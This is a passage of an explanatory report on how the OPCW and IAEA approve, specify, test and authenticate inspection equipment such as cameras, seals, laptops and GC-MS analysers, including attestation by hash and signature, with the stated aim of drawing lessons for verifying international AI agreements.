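# Approval and authentication of inspection equipment in the OPCW and the IAEA, and what it offers AI verification

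## What it means to approve and authenticate inspection equipment

Inspectors who check whether a state is keeping a treaty bring instruments such as cameras, laptops, seals, chemical analysers and radiation detectors. Approval and authentication are the procedures by which the inspectorate and the inspected state come to rely on those instruments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna both have long experience with these procedures. Under an international agreement on AI, both sides would likewise need to be able to rely on the equipment as soon as one country wanted monitoring hardware or software inside another country's data centres.

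When an inspector brings a laptop and a digital camera into a chemical plant, the inspector's own organisation has to worry that somebody working for the host tampered with them earlier, at the airport or in a hotel room, so that the camera drops certain pictures or the laptop changes a figure. The host has to worry that the camera might keep a second copy of every picture in a hidden memory chip, or that the laptop might record the plant's wireless traffic. Either could reveal a production process that has nothing to do with chemical weapons to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

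The rules reflect both worries. Under the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), a digital camera must store its files on a removable medium and keep no data of any kind once the medium is out, which protects the host. A laptop must also have removable storage, and its hardware and software should be in a form that people can easily check against the verified original packages. This check can serve either side, depending on who does it.

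Inspectors need *authentication*, which shows that a device is the genuine, unaltered one and that its data come from it unchanged. The host needs *host certification*, its own finding that the device is safe and reveals no more than the parties agreed. A device can pass one and fail the other. If a camera arrives from The Hague unaltered but its maker built in a hidden memory, the inspectors can trust its pictures, but the host should refuse it. If the host's engineers then remove the memory and also replace the camera's internal software with a version that blurs the labels on drums, the camera is safe for the host but useless to the inspectors.

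It would be simpler if each side could run its checks without disturbing the other's. But a host that opens a laptop to look for a transmitter also has a chance to put something in. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997), the inspected state may examine both hardware and software, but only with members of the inspection team watching throughout, and only by methods that do not interfere with how the equipment works. The conflict runs in the other direction as well, since a sealed box that resists tampering is also a box that the host cannot see into. (Information barriers, which turn a sensitive measurement into a limited result such as yes or no, are one attempt to live with this.)

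### The two organisations

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to declare and destroy any they hold. The convention gives the OPCW three organs: the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party to the convention is a member and has one vote; an Executive Council of 41 elected members; and a Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors and carries out the verification. The secretariat draws up the list of inspection equipment and the Conference approves it. The secretariat then keeps the devices in its custody, calibrates them and protects them against alteration. The convention also requires the OPCW to verify in the least intrusive manner that still achieves its purpose, which gives a host some legal basis for objecting to a device that records too much.

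The IAEA's Statute took effect in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are the inspections, measurements and record checks meant to prevent states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Member states act through a General Conference and a Board of Governors, and a secretariat under a Director General does the technical work. The secretariat matters most for equipment, because approving a type of device for use in inspections is a technical decision, and member states do not vote on a list of devices. The IAEA (2022) calls this approval "authorisation" in its safeguards glossary.

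The two inspectorates also differ in how much equipment they leave on site. An OPCW team mostly takes its devices away when it leaves, although the Convention also provides for instruments that stay on site, for example where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons. The IAEA also uses portable instruments, but it leaves a lot of equipment in place. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reports that in 2009 the agency carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities and had 1,133 video cameras deployed for surveillance.

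A carried device stays with its owners for nearly all of its life and is only briefly at risk. A camera installed in a fuel storage hall stays for months in a building that somebody else runs, with no inspector there to notice a loose panel, and its data may travel over lines that the IAEA does not control. An installed device therefore has to show traces of any attempt to get inside it and produce data that the IAEA can tie to that one device. The IAEA requires both for what it calls unattended monitoring systems, which take measurements continuously without an inspector.

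### Five acts behind the word "approved"

A device that somebody describes as approved may have come through any of five acts, which different people perform at different times:

1. permitting a kind of device;
2. setting its specification;
3. testing a model;
4. checking the individual unit;
5. verifying its data.

In the OPCW, the member states decide which kinds of device are permitted. For example, the Conference allows inspection teams to bring an instant camera, without specifying a brand. The specification then sets measurable requirements for the camera: at least 5 megapixels, at least 512 megabytes of storage, and a weight under 5 kilograms with its case and printer. The same OPCW document contains both the permission and the specification, but they can change separately. The Executive Council approved changes to the camera's entry in 2008, two years before the Conference adopted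 the revised list as a whole.

Testing an equipment model means checking whether a particular product meets the specification and does its job. OPCW suppliers must provide a performance report, and the equipment must still work after, among other things, vibration equivalent to 400 kilometres in a military truck and a drop of 30 centimetres onto a hard floor. Tests like these show that a camera will survive the journey, but not whether an opponent could deceive it. The IAEA examines that risk through a vulnerability assessment, in which its own or outside experts evaluate the equipment's security before the secretariat authorises it.

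A particular model can be surprisingly different from the kind of equipment it is listed under. In the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026), the secretariat announced that it had bought an Apple AirTag and would start using it 30 days later, under the list's entry for GPS satellite positioning. The requirements for that entry include that the device cannot emit signals or interface with other equipment, but an AirTag works by broadcasting a Bluetooth signal to nearby Apple devices. The secretariat stated that all the new items conform to the approved requirements, but did not explain how the AirTag does. There may be a good explanation, but somebody had to judge that the AirTag belongs under that entry, and a state that agreed to the entry in 2010 did not thereby agree to that judgement.

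Approval applies to a type of equipment, but someone may have tampered with the particular camera an inspector carries, so checking the individual unit is a separate step. In OPCW inspections, this check happens at the point of entry into the country. The inspected state may compare the camera with the approved description there and exclude it if the two do not match.

Even a genuine camera of an approved model can leave inspectors with a false record if somebody swaps the files afterwards or feeds old images into the data line. The OPCW's camera entry requires a date and time label but contains nothing about digital signatures, presumably because the inspectors carry the pictures out themselves. Verifying the data matters far more for the IAEA's unattended systems. The IAEA considers it the most important security requirement that data come from the intended source, arrive unchanged and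 belong to a particular time.

### Two uses of "authentication"

The word *authentication* can refer to more than one of these acts. In OPCW texts it applies to individual items. The secretariat attaches documents and devices to each item to authenticate that the secretariat designated and approved it. Under the OPCW procedures of 1997, the documents include the item's description, its specification and an account of how the secretariat calibrated and approved it. An official of the inspected state reads these documents and may refuse the item if they are missing.

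The IAEA defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency itself that information comes from a particular piece of equipment and is genuine. Its 2011 handbook divides this into the integrity of the data (nobody has altered them, and they are not a copy of old data) and their origin.

Equipment can pass one kind of check without passing the other. An OPCW camera whose papers are in order might still hold pictures that somebody has edited. An IAEA camera whose every image passes the agency's checks gives the host no assurance about what else it records. The word "certified" is also ambiguous. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines approved equipment as devices that the secretariat has certified, which is a finding by the inspectorate and is separate from host certification.

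### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Verifying data remotely depends on a few cryptographic techniques, and proposed tools for monitoring AI chips would use the same ones. These techniques matter because a device's maker can usually update its firmware, the low-level software built into the device. An update can change how a camera behaves without changing anything an inspector would see on its circuit board.

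A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. Hash functions are designed to prevent anyone from constructing a second file with the same fingerprint. However, a fingerprint alone does not show who computed it. Digital signatures address this with a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and any change to the message makes the check fail.

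Attestation combines the two: a chip or computer issues a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. Suppose the inspectorate has examined a camera's firmware, the file $F$, and recorded its fingerprint $h^* = H(F)$ as the approved value. Months later the camera starts up in a plant, and a security chip inside it computes the fingerprint $h$ of whatever firmware is loading. The inspectorate's computer, the verifier, sends the chip a random number $n$ that it has never used before. The chip joins $h$ and $n$, signs them with its private key $k$, and sends back $h$ together with the signature

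$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(h, n).$$

The verifier checks $s$ with the chip's public key, using the $n$ that it has just sent, and then compares $h$ with $h^*$. If the approved value starts with 7c1e and the chip reports b09a, somebody has changed the firmware. If all 256 bits agree, the verifier accepts. The random number is there to stop an attacker from recording a good answer today and playing it back next week. (The IAEA gets the same protection for its monitoring data by including a counter or a time value.)

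A match shows only that someone or something holding the signing key signed a message containing the approved fingerprint and the fresh number. If an attacker has copied the key out of the chip, the signer could be a different computer running any software. The IAEA is strict about this kind of failure. Once someone has compromised a component that is critical to a device's security, the agency cannot authenticate the device's information or use it for safeguards conclusions.

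Even if the key is safe, the match shows only that the camera started up with the same bytes the inspectorate examined. Those bytes include any flaw or back door the examiners missed, and an attacker who exploits one after start-up can take over the running program without changing the fingerprint the chip has already computed. These checks also don't verify what is in front of the lens, so a camera with perfect firmware pointed at a photograph of a storage hall will produce a validly signed picture of the photograph.

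A matching fingerprint gives the host even less assurance. The fingerprint covers only the firmware that the chip measured, so a second radio hidden in the casing would not change it. The inspectorate also supplied the approved value, so a match shows the host only that the camera runs the firmware the inspectorate wanted. To know what happens to the camera's pictures, the host has to read the code, or have someone it trusts read it, and then check that nothing else in the camera can store or send them.

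## How the OPCW approves a new kind of equipment, a new specification and a new model

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves it to the OPCW to list the devices that inspectors may bring. Under paragraph 27 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed inspection rules, the secretariat prepares and updates the list and the Conference approves it. In the OPCW's published text, that paragraph also requires the secretariat to take full account of safety at every type of facility where inspectors are likely to use the equipment.

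The list is a decision of the Conference and not part of the treaty, so adding a device does not require a treaty amendment. An amendment would need a separate Amendment Conference, whereas a new device can go on the agenda of an ordinary annual session. Under *Article VIII The Organization*, the part of the Convention that sets up the OPCW's organs, the Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus if it can. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the delegations to agreement. If they still disagree, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough to approve the device, so on paper no single state can keep it off the list.

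However, neither paragraph 27 nor the provision it cites explains what should happen when the secretariat wants to change the list later. Paragraph 27 sends the list to the Conference "pursuant to" Article VIII, paragraph 21(i), which covers only the Conference's first session. At that session, the members were to approve any drafts left by the Preparatory Commission, which had prepared the OPCW's launch. The Conference adopted the first list on 23 May 1997, 24 days after the Convention took effect. A lawyer for the secretariat could have argued that only the first list needed the Conference's approval and that the secretariat could make later updates itself.

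When the Conference added a temperature logger to the list in 2004, however, it described paragraph 27 as requiring that updates, too, be submitted for its consideration and approval. This seems the more natural reading, since the members' approval would mean little if the secretariat could then change the list on its own.

Paragraphs 27 to 30, which deal with equipment, do not mention the Executive Council. Its role rests on two general provisions of Article VIII, under which it supervises the secretariat's activities and carries out functions that the Conference delegates to it. These provisions do not make clear how much say the Council has over equipment, and the members argued about this in 2002.

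### Kinds, specifications and models

The early practice was loose. In 1998, as OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) shows, the Director-General sent new items and revised specifications to the Conference in a single package. The OPCW now handles a new kind of item, a revised specification and a new model differently:

| What is new | Who decides | Governing document | Waiting time |
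|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of item | The Conference, after a recommendation by the Council | Conference decision C-7/DEC.20, 11 October 2002 | No fixed period; 417 days for the temperature logger |
| A specification for an item already on the list | The Council | Conference decision C-8/DEC.3, 22 October 2003 | 60 days for states' comments, then until the Council decides |
| A model that meets an existing specification | The secretariat | A notice from the secretariat to all member states | 30 days from the notice to first use |

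The Conference adopted the procedure for new kinds of item on the last day of its 2002 session, according to OPCW's *Report of the Seventh Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2002). The Director-General analyses and recommends the item in a note, and member states send comments. The Council then considers the item and makes a recommendation, and the Conference decides. The temperature logger went through these steps, as did the revision of the whole list in 2010.

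The OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003) sets out the steps for revising a specification. The Director-General drafts the revision, which must explain the technical benefit of the change and describe the characteristics and capabilities of the item and, where necessary, of its parts and accessories. All member states receive the proposed revisions. The Director-General considers the comments that arrive within 60 days, then submits the specifications and the results of the review to the Council. Once the Council has approved an item, the secretariat may buy only equipment that complies with the new text. If the Council does not approve it, informal consultations follow. The Council approves each item separately, so a dispute over one need not delay the others.

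The Conference takes no part in this, but it keeps some control over the outcome. A technical specification has to agree with the operational requirements, which set out what a device must be able to do, and must not do, during an inspection. The 2003 procedure covers only specifications, so by its wording the Council can use it to raise a camera's minimum resolution, but not to remove an operational requirement that protects the host.

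Old devices can stay in use after a new specification is approved. When the Conference adopted the procedure, it recognised that the secretariat should keep existing equipment until the end of its life, unless the equipment can no longer do its job or newer technology would make inspections more cost-effective. Inspectors may therefore carry two generations of the same item for years, bought to different specifications.

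Member states have used this route regularly. The OPCW's 2010 list attributes changed entries to five Council decisions made between March 2004 and October 2008. The decisions cover the instant camera, protective gloves, sampling kits and the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, among other items. Five decisions in under five years suggest that the Council did not obstruct the process, although the list records only successful proposals.

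### Thirty days' notice for a new model

When the secretariat buys a model that meets a specification already in force, it informs the member states and waits 30 days before using it. In a typical example, OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties* (2021), the Director-General announced on 3 November 2021 that the secretariat had bought several items that met the approved requirements and intended to start using them 30 days later. An annex listed each item's model and supplier, with the suppliers' addresses and telephone numbers.

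The items included everyday goods such as Wiley X safety glasses, a compressor for filling air cylinders and a roll of 3M duct tape. The secretariat had already announced the compressor in 2010, and did so again because it had moved from line 17 to line 38 of the list. It announced the duct tape again because the rolls now came in lengths from 5 to 50 metres.

The secretariat used the same kind of notice for the AirTag as for a longer roll of duct tape, although a host has more to consider with an AirTag. The waiting time depends only on whether the model fits an approved entry.

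Under a condition attached to the list, each state's National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, should have access to every item a "sufficient" time before its use on that state's territory. The secretariat set this time at 30 days, a figure that does not come from the Convention. The OPCW (2008) used the same period in a notice that predates the current list, and the OPCW (2023) used it again. The Conference also asked the Director-General to help National Authorities familiarise themselves with approved equipment, and OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025) is a recent result of that request.

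The 2021 notice invites states to view the equipment, but it does not request comments or require anyone's consent. If a state does not get access to an item, it may refuse to let inspectors use that item on its territory. A state that has seen the item and objects to it is in a weaker position, because it has to show that the model does not match the approved description.

The secretariat's classification of a device therefore matters a great deal, because the secretariat writes the paper that starts each procedure and so initially decides which procedure applies. The 2003 decision contains no test for distinguishing a new model from a new kind of equipment. The 2010 revision listed the hand-held satellite telephone separately and noted that it had never been approved before, although satellite telephone terminals were already on the list. Someone could have argued that a handset is only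 a small terminal. The secretariat used the longer procedure for the telephone and the shorter one for the AirTag, and it is hard to find a principle that explains both choices.

### The temperature logger

A temperature logger, which is among the most harmless kinds of inspection equipment, measures the surrounding temperature at regular intervals and stores the readings. The OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004) contains the Conference's decision on the logger and the complete justification, so readers can follow the device from the first note to the final vote.

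The secretariat wanted the logger to record the temperature of medical kits and chemical samples in transit. Inspection teams carry medical kits with heart drugs, anaesthetics, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and large swings in temperature can make these unsafe. Without a record, staff could not tell whether a kit had overheated on the way, so they had to assume it had and throw medicines away. Teams also carry chemical samples to laboratories, and extreme heat or cold can invalidate the analysis. A laboratory result that might be used against a state is much weaker as evidence if nobody knows whether the sample was exposed to such temperatures.

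The specification has three lines. The device must measure from −30 °C to +50 °C, be accurate to within half a degree, and hold at least 30 days of readings at one every five minutes. That comes to

$$12 \times 24 \times 30 = 8{,}640$$

readings, a trivial amount of memory even then.

The secretariat planned to buy ten loggers at an estimated EUR 200 each, or EUR 2,000 in all. At least five were for the sample containers, and each medical kit in use would get one. The secretariat expected the loggers to last six years or longer. The only part that would run out was a small battery, which would last at least two years, and replacing a broken logger would cost less than repairing it.

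The secretariat also had to name the alternatives it had rejected. It could have insulated the kits and containers, but that would have made them bigger, heavier and more expensive to transport. Or it could have kept discarding medicines without knowing whether they had spoiled, which risked wasting good supplies.

The Director-General recommended the logger in a note of 10 October 2003. The secretariat invited comments from member states and received no negative ones. On 23 March 2004, 165 days after the note, the Council recommended that the Conference approve the logger. The Conference did so on 30 November 2004, 252 days after the Council's recommendation and 417 days after the note.

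More than half of that time was spent waiting for the Conference, which normally meets once a year. Its 2003 session opened ten days after the Director-General's note, much too soon for states to comment and for the Council to form a view. After missing that session, the logger could not be added to the list before the end of 2004, even if nobody objected to it. On the day in March when the Council recommended the logger, it also took a decision on the specification of the sample-collection kit. The secretariat could buy to that specification as soon as the Council had approved it, because specifications do not have to go to the Conference.

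The delay brought almost no benefit for this device. The secretariat presumably went on discarding medicines for another year, and no member used the chance to object. The Conference could perhaps have let the Council approve uncontested additions, since Article VIII allows it to delegate functions. But paragraph 27 names the Conference as the body that approves the list, so a state that disliked a later device could have challenged the Council's approval of it on that ground.

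The justification shows what the members expected to see before they admitted a new kind of device. It sets out the need, the function, the specification, the costs over the device's life, the rejected alternatives and the value added. It does not cover what the device might reveal about the host or how someone could tamper with it. The first omission hardly matters for a thermometer in a medicine box. The second matters more, because a false temperature record could cast doubt on a good sample or make a spoiled one look sound. General requirements on confidentiality and tampering apply to all equipment on the list, so the members may have thought that these were enough.

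### Why states wanted a say over specifications

The Conference could have settled both procedures in 2002 but settled only one. *Emerging From a Trial by Fire?* (Tregonning, 2002), an account of that year's session, reports that the Council had had the drafts on new items and on specifications since February. The Council passed them on without a decision, which Tregonning found regrettable.

At the session, the drafts went to the Committee of the Whole, a working committee of the Conference, under the Dutch ambassador Marc Vogelaar. According to OPCW's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2002), the committee recommended the procedure for new items but disagreed over the third paragraph of the draft on specifications. Delegations agreed that states should be able to review and comment on proposed specifications, and that everyone must fully respect the Council's decision-making role under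 the Convention. They could not agree on wording that would put these principles into practice.

The Conference sent the draft back to the Council and asked it to approve the draft and apply it provisionally. The Council did so two months later, on 12 December 2002, and the Conference gave its final approval in October 2003. Agreeing on how to change a specification had taken twenty months from the draft of February 2002. The agreed procedure includes both principles, with 60 days for comments and the power to approve given to the Council.

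The committee's report does not record who objected or why, but the treaty gives states good reason to care who can change an approved description. Under paragraph 27, an inspected state may not restrict approved equipment that the secretariat considers necessary for the inspection. Its right to exclude a device at the point of entry depends largely on the device not matching the approved description, so that description provides most of the state's protection. If the secretariat could rewrite it alone, it could also decide what equipment every inspected state must admit.

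The instant camera shows how much equipment can change within a single entry. Since the Council changed it in 2008, the entry has covered "film or digital imaging". A chemical company with a secret process has good reason to care about the difference, because the host can look at and count instant prints, while a digital picture is a file that anyone can copy and later enlarge to read a label in the background.

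Money may also have played a part. Member states pay for the equipment, and some of them have companies that would like to sell it. If a specification follows one manufacturer's data sheet closely enough, only one bidder can meet it. In its 2003 decision, the Conference reaffirmed that the secretariat buys its equipment through a transparent process open to all states parties, and gave transparency as one reason for publishing specifications.

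The politics of that year probably made the argument over specifications worse. In April 2002 the members had voted José Bustani, the first Director-General, out of office after a campaign by the United States, which accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani denied the accusations. Rogelio Pfirter, the successor, emphasised transparency and dialogue with member states in the first months in office. The link is a guess, because Tregonning does not make it and the draft is older than the vote. But the argument was not isolated. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, counted both the equipment list and the relationship between the secretariat and the Council among the topics that dominated the early sessions of the Conference.

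There were also reasonable arguments for leaving specifications to the secretariat. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the secretariat both certifies the equipment and prepares the regulations for certifying it. One could infer that the members were meant to agree on the list of equipment, and the technical staff on the details. The Council also needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its full membership, to decide a matter of substance, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Governments do not choose Council delegates for their technical knowledge.

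The practical objection to requiring approval for every change was delay. Five years after the Convention took effect, the OPCW's secretariat reported that manufacturers had stopped making some of the approved equipment and that it increasingly needed to replace items and modify specifications. If every change has to wait for 60 days of comments and a Council decision, inspectors can end up with a specification that no product on sale meets. A state that expects inspections can also sit on the Council, where it could delay approval of an instrument that would find what it is hiding.

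On balance, the members seem to have been right to insist on a say, at least for equipment that records, stores or transmits information. Sixty days is a short delay for letting the engineers of every member state read a text that their governments will later have to accept. The argument is much weaker for gloves and duct tape, which the procedure treats the same way. It would probably work better if it distinguished between the two kinds of equipment.

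### Equipment that states can buy

The 2003 decision also gives states some control over the equipment. It requires the Director-General to write specifications so that equipment meeting them is commercially available to states parties, whether the secretariat buys the equipment or acquires it in some other way. A government that offered the OPCW a detector from its own weapons laboratory would therefore have difficulty getting it approved if no comparable product were on the market.

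A host state benefits considerably if it can buy the same model that the inspectors use. It can take the copy home, open it, record every signal it sends and break it if necessary, whereas a visit to The Hague lets an expert handle a device for only a few hours while its owners watch. Because the host can do this without touching the inspectors' own unit, buying a copy removes much of the conflict between the host's wish to look inside and the inspectors' fear of tampering. But the copy shows only what the model does, so testing it can't rule out that somebody has added something to the unit that arrives at the airport.

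The same access also helps a state that wants to cheat. It can buy the model, practise on it for a year, and learn which seal to lift and which reading to falsify. The OPCW accepts this risk, which may be reasonable as long as inspectors bring most of their equipment with them and take it away afterwards.

The rule is also in tension with paragraph 28, under which the secretariat should, as far as possible, select equipment specifically designed for the particular kind of inspection. An ordinary chemical analyser shows everything it finds, because its usual customers want that. Inspectors need one that shows only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, and such an instrument has few other buyers. But read literally, the rule requires only that equipment meeting the specification be on sale, not that the secretariat buy that product. A specially built device could therefore pass if some commercial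 model meets the same specification, although a state that had bought the commercial model to study would then have studied a different device from the one inspectors use.

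## What the OPCW requires of a device and how the inspected state checks it

An approved description protects a host only if the host's officials can check the actual device against it. In the OPCW's 2010 list, each item has its own entry, which runs to several pages for a chemical analyser and a single line for a compass. Annex 2 sets general criteria for everything on the list.

The annex begins with minimum characteristics for analysers, which also apply to other equipment "where possible". An analyser must be sensitive enough for its purpose, respond quickly and rarely give a false indication. It must identify the chemicals relevant to the inspection without displaying or recording any others. Its operators must be able to limit the result to whether scheduled chemicals (those the Convention lists) are present. They must also be able to remove any part that could hold chemicals or information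 from the site.

For the host, the most valuable criterion is that its officials must be able to verify the suppression at the point of entry, without relying on the manufacturer's word. This is hard to do, because although an operator can show that an analyser detects a nerve agent precursor by injecting some, no single run can show that the analyser records nothing else.

The annex is vaguer about tampering. Protection such as locks and seals "should be incorporated when applicable", but the annex sets no standard for how good it has to be. Each supplier provides a performance report, which helps the secretariat to certify the device. Cost-effectiveness is the main consideration in choosing among devices that meet the needs of verification, so the inspectors will not necessarily get the one that is hardest to tamper with.

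The annex is much more exact about weather and transport. Equipment must work from −25 °C to 45 °C and in humidity of up to 95%. One test simulates the hold of a commercial aircraft climbing to 11,700 metres at 4.1 metres per second, at a temperature of −50 °C. Others simulate blowing sand, six hours of strong sunshine, and 4 centimetres of rain an hour in a wind of 18 metres per second. Manufacturers must supply the test results.

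Even these numbers do not always agree with the individual entries. The annex exempts only laboratory-type analysers from the general temperature range, but the instant camera's entry requires only 0 °C to 40 °C. The main chemical analyser should work from 5 °C to 30 °C according to the annex and from 10 °C to 35 °C according to its own entry. A footnote says the current Agilent model uses the second range, so the entry seems to have been written to match the product. These discrepancies matter because a host may exclude a device that does not match its description.

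### Turning a requirement into a test

Some requirements are easy to check. The inspectors' calculator must handle most scientific functions but must not be programmable, which an official can confirm from the model number and a few minutes of use. Satellite telephones must emit only signals that the host has authorised, and the host must be able to verify this. An engineer with a radio receiver can check a telephone's signals during a test, but the test cannot rule out unauthorised signals later.

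A requirement for seals is harder to write, because every seal resists tampering to some degree. Inspectors put seals on doors, hatches and sample containers to show whether anyone has opened them. Each seal must have a unique, measurable pattern, which the inspectors record when they apply the seal and check when they return. The list also requires that reconstructing a broken seal without leaving evidence of the break take more than 150 hours, and that this be independently verifiable. A laboratory can test this by timing skilled people as they try to reconstruct a broken seal.

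The list gives no reason for choosing 150 hours, but that is longer than a normal inspection of a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses and could serve as weapons or their ingredients. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms, inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at such a plant and then another 24 hours writing the report. A host that broke a seal on the first day would therefore have at most 120 hours to rebuild it.

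The same 150 hours gives much less protection on a door that stays sealed between inspections, because a host with three months can easily find just over six days. The list requires long-term seals to be "highly resistant to tampering" but does not set a longer time for them. The time needed also depends on who makes the attempt. If a contractor needs 200 hours, a government workshop that has practised on a hundred copies may need 20.

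The requirement that people can easily compare a laptop with the verified originals stops halfway to becoming a test, because the list does not define "easily", choose a method or specify who keeps the originals. One method would be to compute a fingerprint of the disk with a hash function and compare it with the fingerprint of the original. The list requires a disk that holds at least 80 gigabytes and delivers at least 70 megabytes per second, so reading a disk of the minimum size and speed from end to end takes

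$$\frac{80{,}000}{70} \approx 1{,}143 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 19 minutes. A host could easily fit that into an airport check. However, the laptop runs Windows, which writes to its disk whenever someone uses it, and a single new log entry would change the fingerprint. The inspectors would need to bring a freshly copied disk, or the two sides would have to agree on which files to compare. The disk's contents also do not include all of the firmware, which sits in separate chips.

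### Limiting what the chemical analyser shows

The best example of a deliberately limited instrument is the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, or GC-MS. Its first half sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where the chemicals travel at different speeds and come out one after another. The second half bombards each chemical with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and counts the fragments of each mass. This produces a spectrum, a row of peaks fairly characteristic of the chemical. Software then looks for the closest match in a library of known spectra.

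With a large commercial library, this would tell the inspectors far more than they need. A sample from a reactor contains solvents, intermediate products and impurities, which a competitor could use to work out how the plant makes its product. The inspectors only need to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals, which the OPCW presentation *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives as the treaty's purpose for sampling in industry.

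The OPCW's specification therefore separates what the hardware can do from what the inspectors may use. The spectrometer must be able to measure masses from 10 to at least 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom has a mass of about one dalton), but for each inspection, software sets the mass range and sensitivity and limits the library to chemicals relevant to the inspection's aims. In the most restrictive setting, the screen shows only whether those chemicals are present. The secretariat must certify each inspection-specific program independently, and if it uses additional measures to limit the instrument, states may inspect those too.

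The specification supplements the software with other safeguards. The parts that acquire, store and compare data must be separable from the parts that control the instrument, and hidden storage is forbidden. The analysis runs on a portable computer with a detachable hard disk. All data that would survive a loss of power can stay at the inspected site, in the joint custody of the secretariat and the host, so if the software records something it should have suppressed, the disk need not leave the country. Locking the disk in a cabinet is probably a more reliable safeguard than having a program discard a spectrum, because a plant manager can watch only the former.

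The OPCW's own library, the Central Analytical Database, determines what an inspector can find in restricted mode. According to a fact sheet from the OPCW's laboratory, it grew from more than 1,000 scheduled chemicals in 2003 to data on more than 5,000 compounds about a decade later. Outside experts validate new entries before the Executive Council approves them. The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data to Be Included* (2024) replaced the previous year's version after the responsible expert group reviewed the procedures at its 57th meeting. The member states thus control both the analyser's specification and the contents of its library.

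The fact sheet warns that restricted mode may prevent analysts from fully characterising a sample, and that a plant could be making a scheduled chemical that is missing from the library. The library will always have gaps, because some entries in the Convention's schedules cover whole families of chemicals and nobody has measured every member.

The restrictions can also make a false alarm harder to recognise. Mallard, in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, describes a long-standing concern that unscheduled chemicals can have spectra similar to those of scheduled ones. A simplified example shows how restrictions could make this worse. Matching programs commonly treat two spectra as lists of peak heights, $a$ and $b$, and calculate a similarity such as

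$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is 1 if the peaks have the same proportions. Suppose the library spectrum of a scheduled chemical has peaks of 100, 60, 20 and 0 at four masses, and a harmless chemical in the sample has peaks of 100, 50, 10 and 15. The similarity is 0.985. An analyst who saw both spectra would notice the fourth peak, which the scheduled chemical does not have, and become suspicious. If the software has cut off the mass range below that peak, the similarity rises to 0.994 and the evidence against the match is gone. In presence-or-absence mode the analyst would not see the peaks at all. (Real programs use more elaborate formulas, and the time that a chemical takes to pass through the tube provides a further check.)

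The usual remedy is to send the sample to better-equipped laboratories. The inspectors divide it into eight portions, give one to the host, use two on site and set five aside. If the Director-General decides on further analysis, at least two independent laboratories receive some of those five. But a laboratory abroad has instruments with no restrictions, so a host that insisted on restricted mode has more to worry about once the sample leaves the site. According to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), the members had still not agreed, despite intense negotiation, on how to protect the confidentiality of samples sent away.

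When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, the analysts may look for any chemical, including chemicals outside the library. A machine that could detect only scheduled chemicals would be easier for a factory to accept, but it would be a poor tool for such an investigation. The OPCW chose one instrument with two modes, so the host has to check that the instrument is in the right mode.

Industry inspections rarely tested this arrangement in the early years. By the end of 2002, the OPCW had used its own approved analytical equipment in only one inspection of a chemical industry site, though it used such equipment routinely at one plant that destroyed chemical weapons. On other occasions, the host's staff analysed samples with the host's equipment while the inspectors watched. The background paper attributes the limited use of sampling to the aims of the first inspections and to cost,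 not to distrust of the instrument. About a decade later, the laboratory's fact sheet reported eight to ten missions a year with sampling and analysis.

### Seeing the device beforehand

A host's engineers can learn more about a device before an inspection than during one. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) lists 36 invitations to examine newly bought equipment between July 1998 and August 2015. The secretariat has continued to issue invitations at a similar pace, including one in April 2025 and another that August (OPCW, 2025). The April notice included an X-ray system only because its supplier had changed. Re-examining it is sensible because a different supplier gives different people access to the device before it reaches The Hague.

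In 1999 the waiting time was sometimes shorter than 30 days. The secretariat announced a Dell laptop on 18 March and could legally use it four days later. That summer it allowed 20 days for a radiation instrument. Since late 1999 the wait has nearly always been about a month, for items as different as gloves and computers.

A state may refuse an item to which the secretariat denied it access, even if the item meets its specification in full. The secretariat repeated this right in its notice of April 2026. The wording leaves it to the state to find that it was denied access, though a state that ignored the invitation would have a weak case. The rule does not deal with a National Authority that was invited but could not afford to send an engineer to The Hague.

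Familiarisation covers both what a device is and how inspectors will use it. For the GC-MS, seeing how it will be used may be more useful, because an engineer who has watched the inspectors switch the software to restricted mode knows what the screen should look like when they do it at the plant.

### From the airport to the plant and back

The host gets notice before the equipment arrives. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches a Schedule 2 plant in the United Kingdom. In India, the notification lists the approved equipment the team will carry or send as cargo, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual by India's National Authority.

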